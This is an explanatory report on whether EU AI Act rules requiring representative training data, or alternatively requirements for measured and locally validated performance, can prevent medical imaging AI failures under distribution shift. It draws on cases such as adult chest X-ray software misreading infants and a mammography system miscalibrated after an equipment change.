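# Can rules on representative training data prevent AI failures under distribution shift?

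## What representative data and distribution shift mean

A machine-learning model learns from examples and works best on cases that resemble them. In medicine, the examples are the scans, test results and records of past patients. A model built on one set of patients may do worse on another, such as people of a different age or ancestry, or patients at a hospital with different equipment. Statisticians call any difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it meets in use *distribution shift*. Several laws and guidelines address this risk by requiring that the data used to develop a high-stakes system represent the people who will depend on it. How much such a rule can help depends on the kind of shift and on what "represent" means.

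Lunit developed its chest X-ray software, a commercial product that marks possible disease, for people aged 19 and over. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2022) ran it on 2,273 X-rays of children to see whether it could be used for them too. One was a normal X-ray of a four-month-old girl, taken at a South Korean hospital in spring 2021. The software gave it an abnormality score of 88%, where 15% is enough to raise an alarm, and marked her thymus as a nodule and a patch of diseased lung. The thymus is an immune gland in the upper chest that is large in infants and much smaller in adults. Excluding enlarged hearts, which doctors diagnose differently in small children, 81.5% of the patients the software got wrong were two years old or younger.

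Her case fits a wider pattern. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of how imaging software built for adults performed on children. Performance fell in 18 of them, and it fell most at age two and under. Lunit's large training set had 262,445 images, all of adults, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025). A product like this could satisfy a rule that its training data represent its *intended* patients even if the data included no infants.

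### How developers measure a model

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually split their data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set. During training, developers check its progress on the validation set to catch memorisation of the training examples. They hold back the test set until training is over, then use it to estimate how the model will perform on new cases. If they reuse the same test set over many rounds of revision, information from it leaks into the model and the estimate becomes too optimistic.

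Clinicians use "validation" differently, to mean testing a finished model. *External validation* means testing on data from a place or time not used in building the model. *Local validation* is external validation done by or for the hospital that will use the model, with data from its own patients.

Agarwal and colleagues reported the usual performance measures for the Lunit software on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14, of whom 200 had a relevant disease.

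- Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the model flags: 175 of the 200, or 87.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom it misses: the other 25, or 12.5%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears: 624 of 758, or 82.3%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which comes to 84.9%.
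- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The software got 0.94.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so unlike the other measures, it does not depend on the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold from 15, the setting for adults, to 44.5 increased specificity to 92.4% and reduced sensitivity to 80% without changing the model. A model can therefore keep an excellent AUC in a new hospital and still raise far too many alarms, or too few.

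### Three kinds of shift

A model takes an input X, such as an image, and predicts an output Y, such as a diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes *covariate shift* as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. It lists differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes in medical imaging.

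Breast screening provides an example of distribution shift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women in the UK. It recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. (The two machines imaged different women, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap.) The team then ran the system silently in London clinics in 2023, using an alarm threshold based on 2016 data. At two screening services it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. AUC stayed at 0.98 throughout, so the system still ranked cases well, but the 2016 threshold no longer suited the new data. The researchers also saw no systematic disparity between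 demographic groups, so checking the demographic makeup of the data would not have given much warning.

*Prevalence shift* is a change in how common the disease is, P(Y), while the disease looks the same in those who have it. Only 20 of Shin and colleagues' 2,273 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94% for that condition, but only 11.7% of its alarms were correct, because so many children did not have the condition that a 6% false alarm rate produced far more false alarms than there were true cases. At a heart clinic where half the children have the condition, about 94% of the software's alarms would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

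Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how much such changes can distort performance scores. They trained classifiers for 30 medical image tasks and compared scores on evenly balanced test data with scores on data in which one class outnumbered another by up to ten to one. Accuracy changed by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, another common performance measure, by up to 0.46. AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on prevalence, which is one reason to prefer them when comparing sites. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model's outputs to the new prevalence. Of 53 publications that had used the same data, one mentioned doing so.

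Under *concept shift*, the correct answer for the same input changes. Doctors judge heart size on an X-ray by the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's. A normal ratio is below 50% in adults and below 60% in newborns. One three-month-old boy in the Korean study had a ratio of exactly 50%, which is normal for his age, but the software reported an enlarged heart. More adult data would not have corrected this, because the software's answer was reasonable for an adult.

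Authors do not agree on these labels. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines arrived and would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. The paper calls this "data shift", although the link between a patient's condition and the chance of dying is what changed. Castro and colleagues use five categories, including separate ones for a change of scanner and a change in how doctors label images.

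The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a correction designed for prevalence shift can drastically worsen a model's results if the true cause is covariate shift. When only the population changes, the theory is fairly encouraging. Castro and colleagues note that a flexible enough model remains valid in the new population if the training data covered the full range of cases, but they offer no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from that data. This need for coverage is the best theoretical argument for caring about what a dataset contains.

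### Splitting a rise in error into two parts

Suppose a model's error rises when it moves from development to use. Part of the rise may come from meeting more patients of a kind it always handled badly. The rest comes from doing worse on some kind of patient than it did before. A short formula separates the two. Let p_g be the share of subgroup g in the development data and q_g its share in use, and let R_dev,g and R_use,g be the model's error on that subgroup in each setting. Then

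change in overall error = Σ (q_g − p_g) · R_dev,g + Σ q_g · (R_use,g − R_dev,g)

The first sum is the *mix change* and the second is the *within-group change*. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the formula, because the q_g · R_dev,g terms cancel and leave the error in use minus the error in development.

Take a model with an error of 5% in group A and 20% in group B.

| Setting | Share of A / B | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
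|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 90 / 10 | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Use, new mix of patients | 50 / 50 | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Use, new mix at a new hospital | 50 / 50 | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |

The overall error almost doubles between the first row and the second, though the model's error rate within each group stays the same. The mix change is (0.5 − 0.9) × 5% + (0.5 − 0.1) × 20%, or 6 points. In the third row, the error in group B rises to 30%, for example because the new hospital records disease differently. That adds a within-group change of 0.5 × 10%, or 5 points.

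Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the general version of this and suggest different remedies for each part. If the mix is the cause, reweighting the existing data or collecting more from the rarer groups may be enough. If the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, developers may need labelled data from the new setting, or different inputs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that economists have long split differences between groups, such as pay gaps, in a similar way, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

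The formula's split between within-group change and change in the mix depends on the order of the steps, which is a matter of convention. If we raise group B's error first and change the mix second, the total is still 11 points, but the formula attributes 1 to within-group change and 10 to the mix.

The formula also needs a development error for every group, but the Lunit case has none for infants because the data included no infants. Cai and colleagues can compare the two settings only on the kinds of case that appear in both, and they put poor results on rare or unseen cases in a separate term.

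Whether a shift is a within-group change or a mix change depends on how the groups are defined, which is the most important point for rule-making. The arrival of a new mammography machine is a within-group change if the British women are sorted by age or ethnicity, but a mix change if they are sorted by machine, since more women are now screened on the newer model. A rule about group shares can address a change only if its drafters named the relevant group and data from that group already existed, and nobody in 2016 could have collected images from a machine that came to market later.

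### What "representative" means

In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six ways writers used the phrase "representative sample". Some writers used it to praise their data without giving evidence. Others meant that no selective force had shaped the sample, or that the sample was a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. The phrase could also mean a typical or ideal case, or it could mean coverage, where every part of the population appears in the sample in whatever proportion. Finally, some writers used it as a placeholder for a sampling method they then described.

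Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found all six notions in use in machine learning. They added the "copycat", synthetic data made to resemble a real population, and "no notion", where authors do not discuss what their data represent. Of 108 papers that presented new datasets at a leading conference in 2021, 61% appealed to coverage, 14% appealed to the miniature, and about 9% only asserted that their data were representative.

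Regulators have to choose between requiring a miniature and requiring coverage, which lead to different datasets at any fixed size. Suppose a group makes up 1% of patients and a model needs 1,000 examples from that group to learn what disease looks like in it. A miniature would have to contain 100,000 patients to include that many. A dataset of 10,000 could also include them, but the group would then make up 10% of the dataset, ten times its share of the population, so the dataset would no longer be a miniature. Unlimited data would remove the conflict, but medical datasets are rarely large enough to avoid it.

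Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the trade-off on US census records. They drew samples of about 31,000 Californians and fitted a simple income-prediction model to each. One kind of sample was a miniature by age, sex and race. The other favoured people with unusual combinations of traits, to cover the whole range. The miniature did better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.8321. When the researchers applied the models to the 49 other states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50. It also produced less unequal predictions for White people and Native Americans. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the California data, so a miniature included only about 280 of them.

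This was a linear model of income, so the size of the effect may not carry over to something as different as a hospital scanner. The direction makes sense, though. A miniature minimises average error in the population it was drawn from, where the majority dominates the average, while coverage gives some protection in other populations but makes the model less accurate for the majority.

Training data can cover every subgroup without including them in equal shares. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealised classifier under thousands of mixes of four subgroups. An equal split gave an average accuracy across the groups of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from equal. A rule that requires equal shares may therefore cost a good deal and improve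 accuracy little compared with a cheaper mix.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a more demanding definition, under which data are representative if they contain enough to allow accurate predictions for members of every relevant group. This is probably what most people want from representative data. But nobody can verify it by counting the people from each group, because how much data is enough depends on the model and the disease. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) go further and would judge representativeness by a model's results rather than by the contents of its data. They argue that a set of skin images can match the proportions of its source population and still yield poor predictions for darker skin.

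### Three kinds of rule

A *composition rule*, or representativeness mandate, specifies who or what must be in a dataset, and in what amounts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act contains one. An *evaluation requirement* obliges the developer to show measured performance on named groups, sites or conditions, but lets the developer choose how to achieve it. A *robustness requirement* obliges the developer to maintain performance across a defined range of changes, including changes absent from the data. One technique aimed at this is group-robust training, which tunes a model to do as well as possible on the group it serves worst.

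For X-ray software meant for patients of all ages, a composition rule would require the dataset to include images of infants. An evaluation requirement would make the maker publish the software's error rate for infants. A robustness requirement would make the maker keep the software accurate across a stated range of anatomy and equipment, even if the maker lacked examples of some of it.

Composition rules can apply to training data or to test data, and the two are easy to confuse because a single sentence often covers both. One example is *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national regulators. According to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, one of its principles is that training and test data should both reflect the intended patients, and another is that the two sets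 should be independent of each other.

Unlike a rule on training data, which aims to change the model, a rule on test data changes what people know about it. In the worked example, if the developer rebuilds the test set to match the 50/50 mix in use, the reported error rises from 6.5% to the true 12.5%, and the test data no longer differ in mix from the data in use. Patients in group B still face an error of 20%, and they benefit only if a regulator or hospital sees the new figure and acts on it.

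Suppose instead that the developer adds training data from group B, which cuts the group's error to 10% without hurting group A. The overall error in use falls to 7.5%, and patients are better off even if nobody looks at the test results. Experiments that vary the training mix can directly test whether extra data reduces error, but they provide little evidence about the value of test-set rules. The relevant evidence for those rules comes from cases in which a failure went unnoticed because nobody had measured it.

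The two kinds of dataset also need different amounts of data from small groups. A test set needs enough sick people from each group to estimate the false negative rate precisely, and a miniature seldom has them. In the Korean study, the 90% sensitivity for enlarged hearts was based on 20 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. The British breast-screening study included 115,973 women, but only 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity, and very few of those had cancer. The system's sensitivity for this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first human reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference.

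## The case for requiring representative data

Supporters of rules on the composition of training data argue that a model cannot learn what disease looks like in people whose scans it never received. The people missing from medical datasets are often those whom health services already treat badly. Without such rules, supporters argue, developers will use whatever data they have, and the same patients will again be served badly wherever hospitals install the product. The European Union has created a legal duty based on this reasoning.

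The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. Apart from bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. In the preamble to the amendments, the EU calls the detection and correction of bias "a substantial public interest" because this protects people from discrimination and other harm.

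### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 governs the data behind high-risk systems. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, paragraph 2 requires developers to assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases likely to affect health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against any they find. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act, and work out how to address them. For example, a company building X-ray software for patients of all ages would have to notice that its archive had no X-rays of infants, and plan a remedy, before selling the product.

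Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also be as complete and free of errors as possible, and have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom hospitals or other users will use the system. Developers may combine datasets to meet these requirements, so an archive with few children can pass if the developer adds one from a children's hospital.

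Paragraph 3 sets no shares or minimum numbers. It also doesn't specify whether "representative" data must match the proportions of the population or cover every part of it. "Complete" suggests coverage, but "statistical properties" could mean either.

Paragraph 4 extends the duty to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, which datasets must take into account as far as the intended purpose requires. This answers the common complaint that composition rules only cover demographic groups. For a system like the one in the British breast-screening study, paragraph 4 gives a regulator grounds to ask about the model of mammography machine and the age of the data.

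Some high-risk systems involve no training at all, for example software that applies rules written by experts. For these, paragraph 6 applies the data requirements only to the test set. (The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page leaves out both the word "sufficiently" and the limit to test data. It carries a warning that it has no legal force.)

The Act treats a system's accuracy and robustness separately, in Article 15.

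### Permission to use sensitive data

To check whether a dataset includes enough patients of each ethnicity, a developer must know the patients' ethnicity. EU data-protection law forbids processing such information, along with health and genetic data, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the original Act created one. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines that exception. The 2026 amendments replaced Article 10(5) with a wider version in a new Article 4a.

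*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions. Developers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit its re-use and apply strong security, such as replacing names with codes, and they must control and document access. They may not pass the data to other parties. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed it.

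Article 4a also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems. A hospital may now have a legal basis for checking how its software performs on different ethnic groups, but Article 4a does not require any of these developers or users to look for bias.

The conditions protect patients' privacy but work somewhat against the purpose of the rule. A developer that deletes the ethnicity records after correcting one version of a model may have to collect them again to check the next. If courts read the ban on sharing literally, an outside auditor would find it hard to confirm what a developer reports about its own data.

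### When the duties begin, and whether they cover medical devices

No developer has yet had to comply with Article 10. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two starting dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which Annex I lists. Medical devices belong here.

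Before the amendments, the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Article 4a already applies so that developers can look for bias before the main duties begin.

A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. X-ray software on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years with training data that nobody has checked against Article 10.

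For much of 2026, it was unclear whether the Act would cover medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply to products under the laws in Section B, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each of those laws instead. Two committees of the European Parliament proposed deleting Section A and moving the device laws to Section B. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, objected that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations, which it called "a serious regulatory gap with real risks for patients".

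The industry wanted the change. MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, had argued for putting any AI requirements into the existing device laws, so that companies would follow one set of rules instead of two. Team-NB, which represents the private bodies that assess devices for approval, thought the choice would not change what developers had to do, because the requirements would have moved into device law anyway.

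Medical devices stayed in Section A. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, negotiators rejected a carve-out for them in the deal of 7 May 2026, and only a narrow category, such as certain low-risk devices that makers certify themselves, may be exempt from the high-risk duties. The final regulation moves only machinery to Section B, and its preamble names the two EU device laws, the Medical Devices Regulation and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, as Section A laws. The regulation also lets the Commission limit particular duties where a Section A law already provides equivalent protection.

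Article 10 might add something to existing medical device law. Fimea, Finland's medicines regulator, describes that law as requiring *clinical* data to be reliable and to represent the device's intended use. The AI Act adds requirements for training, validation and test data. By this account, the older laws cover the evidence that a device works, and Article 10 also covers the data used to develop it.

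A separate bill could still undo the result. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that also amends the list in Annex I (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, the bill would move both device laws to Section B and free AI devices from the high-risk requirements. The Commission would keep the power to introduce specific requirements later. For machinery, by contrast, the July 2026 regulation obliges the Commission to write equivalent requirements and have them apply by August 2028. Health Action International therefore has more reason to fear a gap under the bill than Team-NB's assurance suggests.

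Parliament's health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Parliament aims to hold a full vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments and must also agree to the bill. Unless the bill changes this first, the AI Act will bind AI medical devices from August 2028.

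### The STANDING Together recommendations

Support for better data also comes from medicine. STANDING Together is an international project led by the University of Birmingham and one of the city's hospital trusts. The National Health Service's AI Lab and the Health Foundation, a British charity, funded it, and its partners included regulators, universities, patient groups and companies. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) published its conclusions in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*.

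More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The organisers reviewed existing guidance, drafted 32 candidate items and put them to 194 participants from 25 countries, who voted and commented over three rounds of surveys and a final meeting. This process produced 29 recommendations, in two parts.

Under the first part, people who assemble health datasets should document each dataset's contents and limitations, including which groups it leaves out and how its collectors recorded traits such as ethnicity. Under the second, people who use datasets to build or test AI should identify in advance which groups the technology might harm in its particular setting, compare its performance across those groups, and report how the data's limitations could affect them.

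Alderman and colleagues present the recommendations as prompts for inquiry rather than a checklist. They hold that every dataset has limitations, that documenting them honestly makes a dataset more valuable, and that failing to do so is itself a limitation. A curator could follow every recommendation and still publish a dataset with no infants in it, as long as they clearly documented the omission.

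This broad coalition therefore backs something milder than Article 10(3). It asks for disclosure and testing by group but does not require datasets to have a particular composition. It shares the Act's premise that a dataset's contents matter for safety, and the documentation it asks for would make a composition rule much easier to enforce, since a regulator cannot check a dataset's composition if nobody recorded it.

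### Why data from a group should help that group

The statistical argument for composition rules is that a model's error on a group depends on how many examples it has from that group, and that the first few hundred matter most. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put this into a formula. Let n_g be the number of training examples from group g, and n the total number from all groups. The model's expected loss on the group, a measure of its error, is roughly

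loss on group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

The first term shrinks only as the developer adds examples from the group itself. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, because some of what a model learns from one group applies to others. For example, it can learn a good deal about children's ribs from adults' ribs. The constants σ² and τ² set the scale of each term, and p and q set how quickly the terms shrink. All four can differ between groups.

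The last term, δ, is the loss that remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects. For example, an X-ray may not show an early tumour, the doctors who labelled the images may have made mistakes, or the model may be too simple to capture the pattern.

Suppose σ² = 1, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.08, and leave the middle term aside.

| Examples from the group | First term | First term plus δ |
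|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 400 halves the first term but does not change δ. The developer needs another 1,200 examples to halve that term again, and even 10,000 examples cannot bring the total below 0.08.

With the same constants, adding 300 examples to a small group that has 100 lowers that group's loss by 0.05. Adding 300 examples to a large group that has 10,000 lowers its loss by about 0.00015. The core of the case for coverage is that, in a lopsided dataset, extra data help far more in groups with few examples.

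Rolf and colleagues used the formula to work out the best mix for a dataset of fixed size. If all groups have the same constants and the aim is the lowest *average* loss, each group's share of the data should be proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of patients should supply about 19% of the training data. So even a developer who cares only about average loss should include more data from minorities than a dataset that mirrors the population would.

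This seems to conflict with Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment, in which the miniature gave better average predictions for other Californians. A likely explanation is that their model was linear and had to fit everyone with a single set of weights, so oversampling unusual people made its predictions worse for everyone else. In the formula, data from one group make the model worse for another only by taking up room in the dataset. Large, flexible models behave more like this, though none fits the formula perfectly.

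The formula also assumes that the group's future patients resemble its past ones. It therefore supports composition rules as a remedy for changes in the mix of groups, but not for changes within a group. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a thousand more images from the old one may not help patients scanned on the new one, and the loss on their images could level off well above the old δ.

The formula also does not cover a group that is absent from the training data. Its first term becomes infinite at n_g = 0, and Rolf and colleagues apply it only above some minimum number of examples. It implies that the Lunit developers would have gained a lot from adding the first few hundred infants to their training data, but it cannot be used to predict how well the software would work on infants if the data included none.

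How much a composition rule can help therefore depends on how a group's loss divides between the first term and δ. Two groups might both have a loss of 0.18, with a first term of 0.10 and a δ of 0.08 in one group, and 0.01 and 0.17 in the other. More data could cut the first group's loss by more than half but would barely change the second's. Only experiments that vary the allocation of training data can distinguish the two cases.

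### Acting early, and changing what developers buy

Supporters also give a practical reason for regulating data instead of waiting for results: a regulator can check a dataset before the product is used on anyone, whereas evidence of a failure in a small group takes a long time to build up. The British breast-screening study was large, but it could not establish whether the software worked less well for women of mixed ethnicity. A table of the training data would show from the start if it included almost no such women. In genetic testing, laboratories whose reference data included too few Black people gave some patients false results before anyone traced the cause.

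A regulator can also inspect a dataset without having the model. Companies guard their software closely, and running it takes expertise and equipment, but a list of patients' ages, hospitals and scanner types is easy to read. Developers often retrain and update their models, and may build several on the same data, so a check on the data can remain useful after the model has changed. However, such a list doesn't show the quality of the images or labels, so a thousand infant X-rays with wrong diagnoses would count the same as a thousand with correct ones.

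The last reason is financial. Developers tend to use the data that are easiest to get, often from large hospitals with good digital archives, and their own headline figures may give them little reason to look elsewhere. In the worked example, suppose the small group makes up 1% of patients and the large group 99%. Adding 300 examples from the small group then reduces *average* loss by 0.0005, about 3.4 times as much as adding 300 from the large group. If an image from the small group costs more than 3.4 times as much as one from the large group, a company that wants the lowest average loss for its budget will buy more images from the large group.

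The company would be acting sensibly by its own measure, but the small group's loss would stay at 0.18 when it could have been 0.13. A composition rule makes the more expensive data a condition of selling the product. It also protects careful companies from rivals who would undercut them by skipping that expense. An evaluation requirement could create a similar incentive if regulators refused products that performed poorly for any group, so this argument supports having some rule more than it supports a composition rule.

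### How much is "sufficiently"?

Critics of Article 10 can fairly object that "sufficiently representative" is too vague to enforce. A developer with 200 infants in its dataset cannot tell from the text whether that is enough, and two inspectors could disagree in good faith.

Supporters reply that a dataset only has to suit the product's stated purpose, not represent all of humanity. But the company writes that statement, so it can avoid the cost of collecting data from children by labelling the product for adults only. Supporters can count even this as progress, since a clear label warns hospitals where the product is untested. However, the label protects children only if hospitals follow it, and children are still left without a product that works for them.

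The other half of the reply is that technical standards will fill in the detail. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these standards should make it easier to turn legal requirements into concrete working processes. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the corresponding parts of the law unless someone shows otherwise.

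The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for datasets, prEN 18284, since September 2024. According to the *Artificial Intelligence* entry from DIN, the German standards body, it will provide "metrics and methodology" for assessing qualities such as representativeness and completeness in training, validation and test data.

Progress on the standards has been slow. Davenport (2025), who chaired the group writing the draft data standard, outlined it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. At that point the draft had chapters on planning, labelling, releasing and maintaining datasets, and on keeping test data independent. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading for measures of bias in a companion standard on bias. The group had decided not to standardise the old exception for sensitive data, partly because it did not know how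 to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary", which Article 4a keeps.

The committee published a standard on quality management in 2026, according to a list of its main standards on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards website. The list includes no published dataset standard with requirements, only a technical report, *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024). That report gives an overview of other standards and has no link to any EU law, according to its page on the Estonian standards body's website. The "pr" in prEN 18284 marks it as a draft. The promised definition of "sufficiently representative" does not yet exist in a form that a company could follow or an inspector could apply.

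Even a finished standard may not set a pass mark. A metric can measure how far the ages in a dataset differ from those of the intended patients, but not how large a difference is safe. The scaling law suggests a better definition, that a group has enough data when the law's first term for that group falls below some tolerance t. This happens once n_g reaches (σ²/t)^(1/p). With σ² = 1, p = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.02, that takes 2,500 examples. If p is 0.3 instead, it takes about 460,000. Developers can estimate p only by training the model on datasets of different sizes, so an inspector cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a group has enough data.

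## The case for requiring proof of performance

If an inspector can't tell whether a dataset has enough data on a group, they could instead check how often the finished product makes errors on that group. Supporters want regulators to demand measured results for each group and site, and to leave the choice of training data to the developer.

A regulator that requires proof of performance doesn't need to know which remedy a product needs, as the scaling law shows. Suppose the regulator caps the loss at 0.15 for the two groups whose loss is 0.18. For the group with a δ of 0.08, the developer can comply by raising the number of examples from 100 to about 205. For the group with a δ of 0.17, more examples can't bring the loss down to 0.15, so the developer has to find better images, correct the labels, change the model or stop selling the product for that group.

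Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it afterward. Companies sell the same model to many hospitals, and no dataset represents them all. Many models also use operational data about how a hospital delivers care, which can differ between hospitals even when the patients are alike. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible.

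Few people would rely on proof of performance alone, though Morales-Forero and colleagues, who would judge representativeness itself by a model's results, come close. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call for more testing in more places, but they also advise developers to build models on data from several sites where possible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on measured performance but also asks about training data.

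### Why one good test is not enough

The simplest performance rule requires the developer to break down its test results by subgroup before sale. Such results can mislead if the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for finding hip fractures on X-rays, which had an AUC of 0.78 on test images from the hospitals that supplied its training images. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on hospital factors, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The model seems to have relied on clues about who gets an X-ray and how, which a count of patients by age and sex would not have exposed.

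External validation is a harder test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies in which most models did worse on external data. In almost a quarter of the studies, performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Testing a model at one external site can still give a misleading result. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model for predicting hospital deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 the model predicted, but in a new setting that number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. A developer that tested at a single site could have found that the model greatly overestimated the risk, or that it missed almost half the deaths.

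Performance results also go out of date. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so anyone who tracked only AUC would have missed the problem. Supporters of performance rules therefore want local validation before use and monitoring afterwards.

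### How a hospital would run a local validation

Youssef and colleagues propose testing a model on a hospital's past records, then running it silently, tuning it and repeating the process. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for models that a single hospital will use. A hospital considering chest X-ray software could combine these steps with statistical advice from Van Calster and colleagues, as follows.

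1. Before anyone sees a result, the hospital writes down which patients the software is for, what staff will do when it raises an alarm, and the worst performance it will accept. The performance of its own doctors is a natural yardstick.
2. It runs the software on old X-rays for which doctors have since confirmed the diagnosis. This reveals missing inputs and gross errors without risk to anyone.
3. It runs the software in silent mode. The software scores each new X-ray, but staff don't see the score, and the hospital later compares it with the diagnosis.
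4. It calculates sensitivity, specificity and *calibration*, overall and for each group and scanner. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the disease. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 people with the disease, and as many without it.
5. If the results are poor, it can move the alarm threshold, recalibrate the scores or *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on local data. It then tests the adjusted model on later patients.
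6. If the model passes, staff start using it. The hospital studies its effect on care and repeats the test regularly, and also whenever something important changes, such as the scanner.

Neither Youssef and colleagues nor Van Calster and colleagues give a number at which a hospital should stop, but Van Calster and colleagues reject the common practice of calling a model valid once its AUC passes 0.7 or 0.8. AUC can fall simply because patients at a new site are more alike and therefore harder to rank. In a study of 104 heart-disease models, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external tests, and greater similarity among patients explained about a third of the fall.

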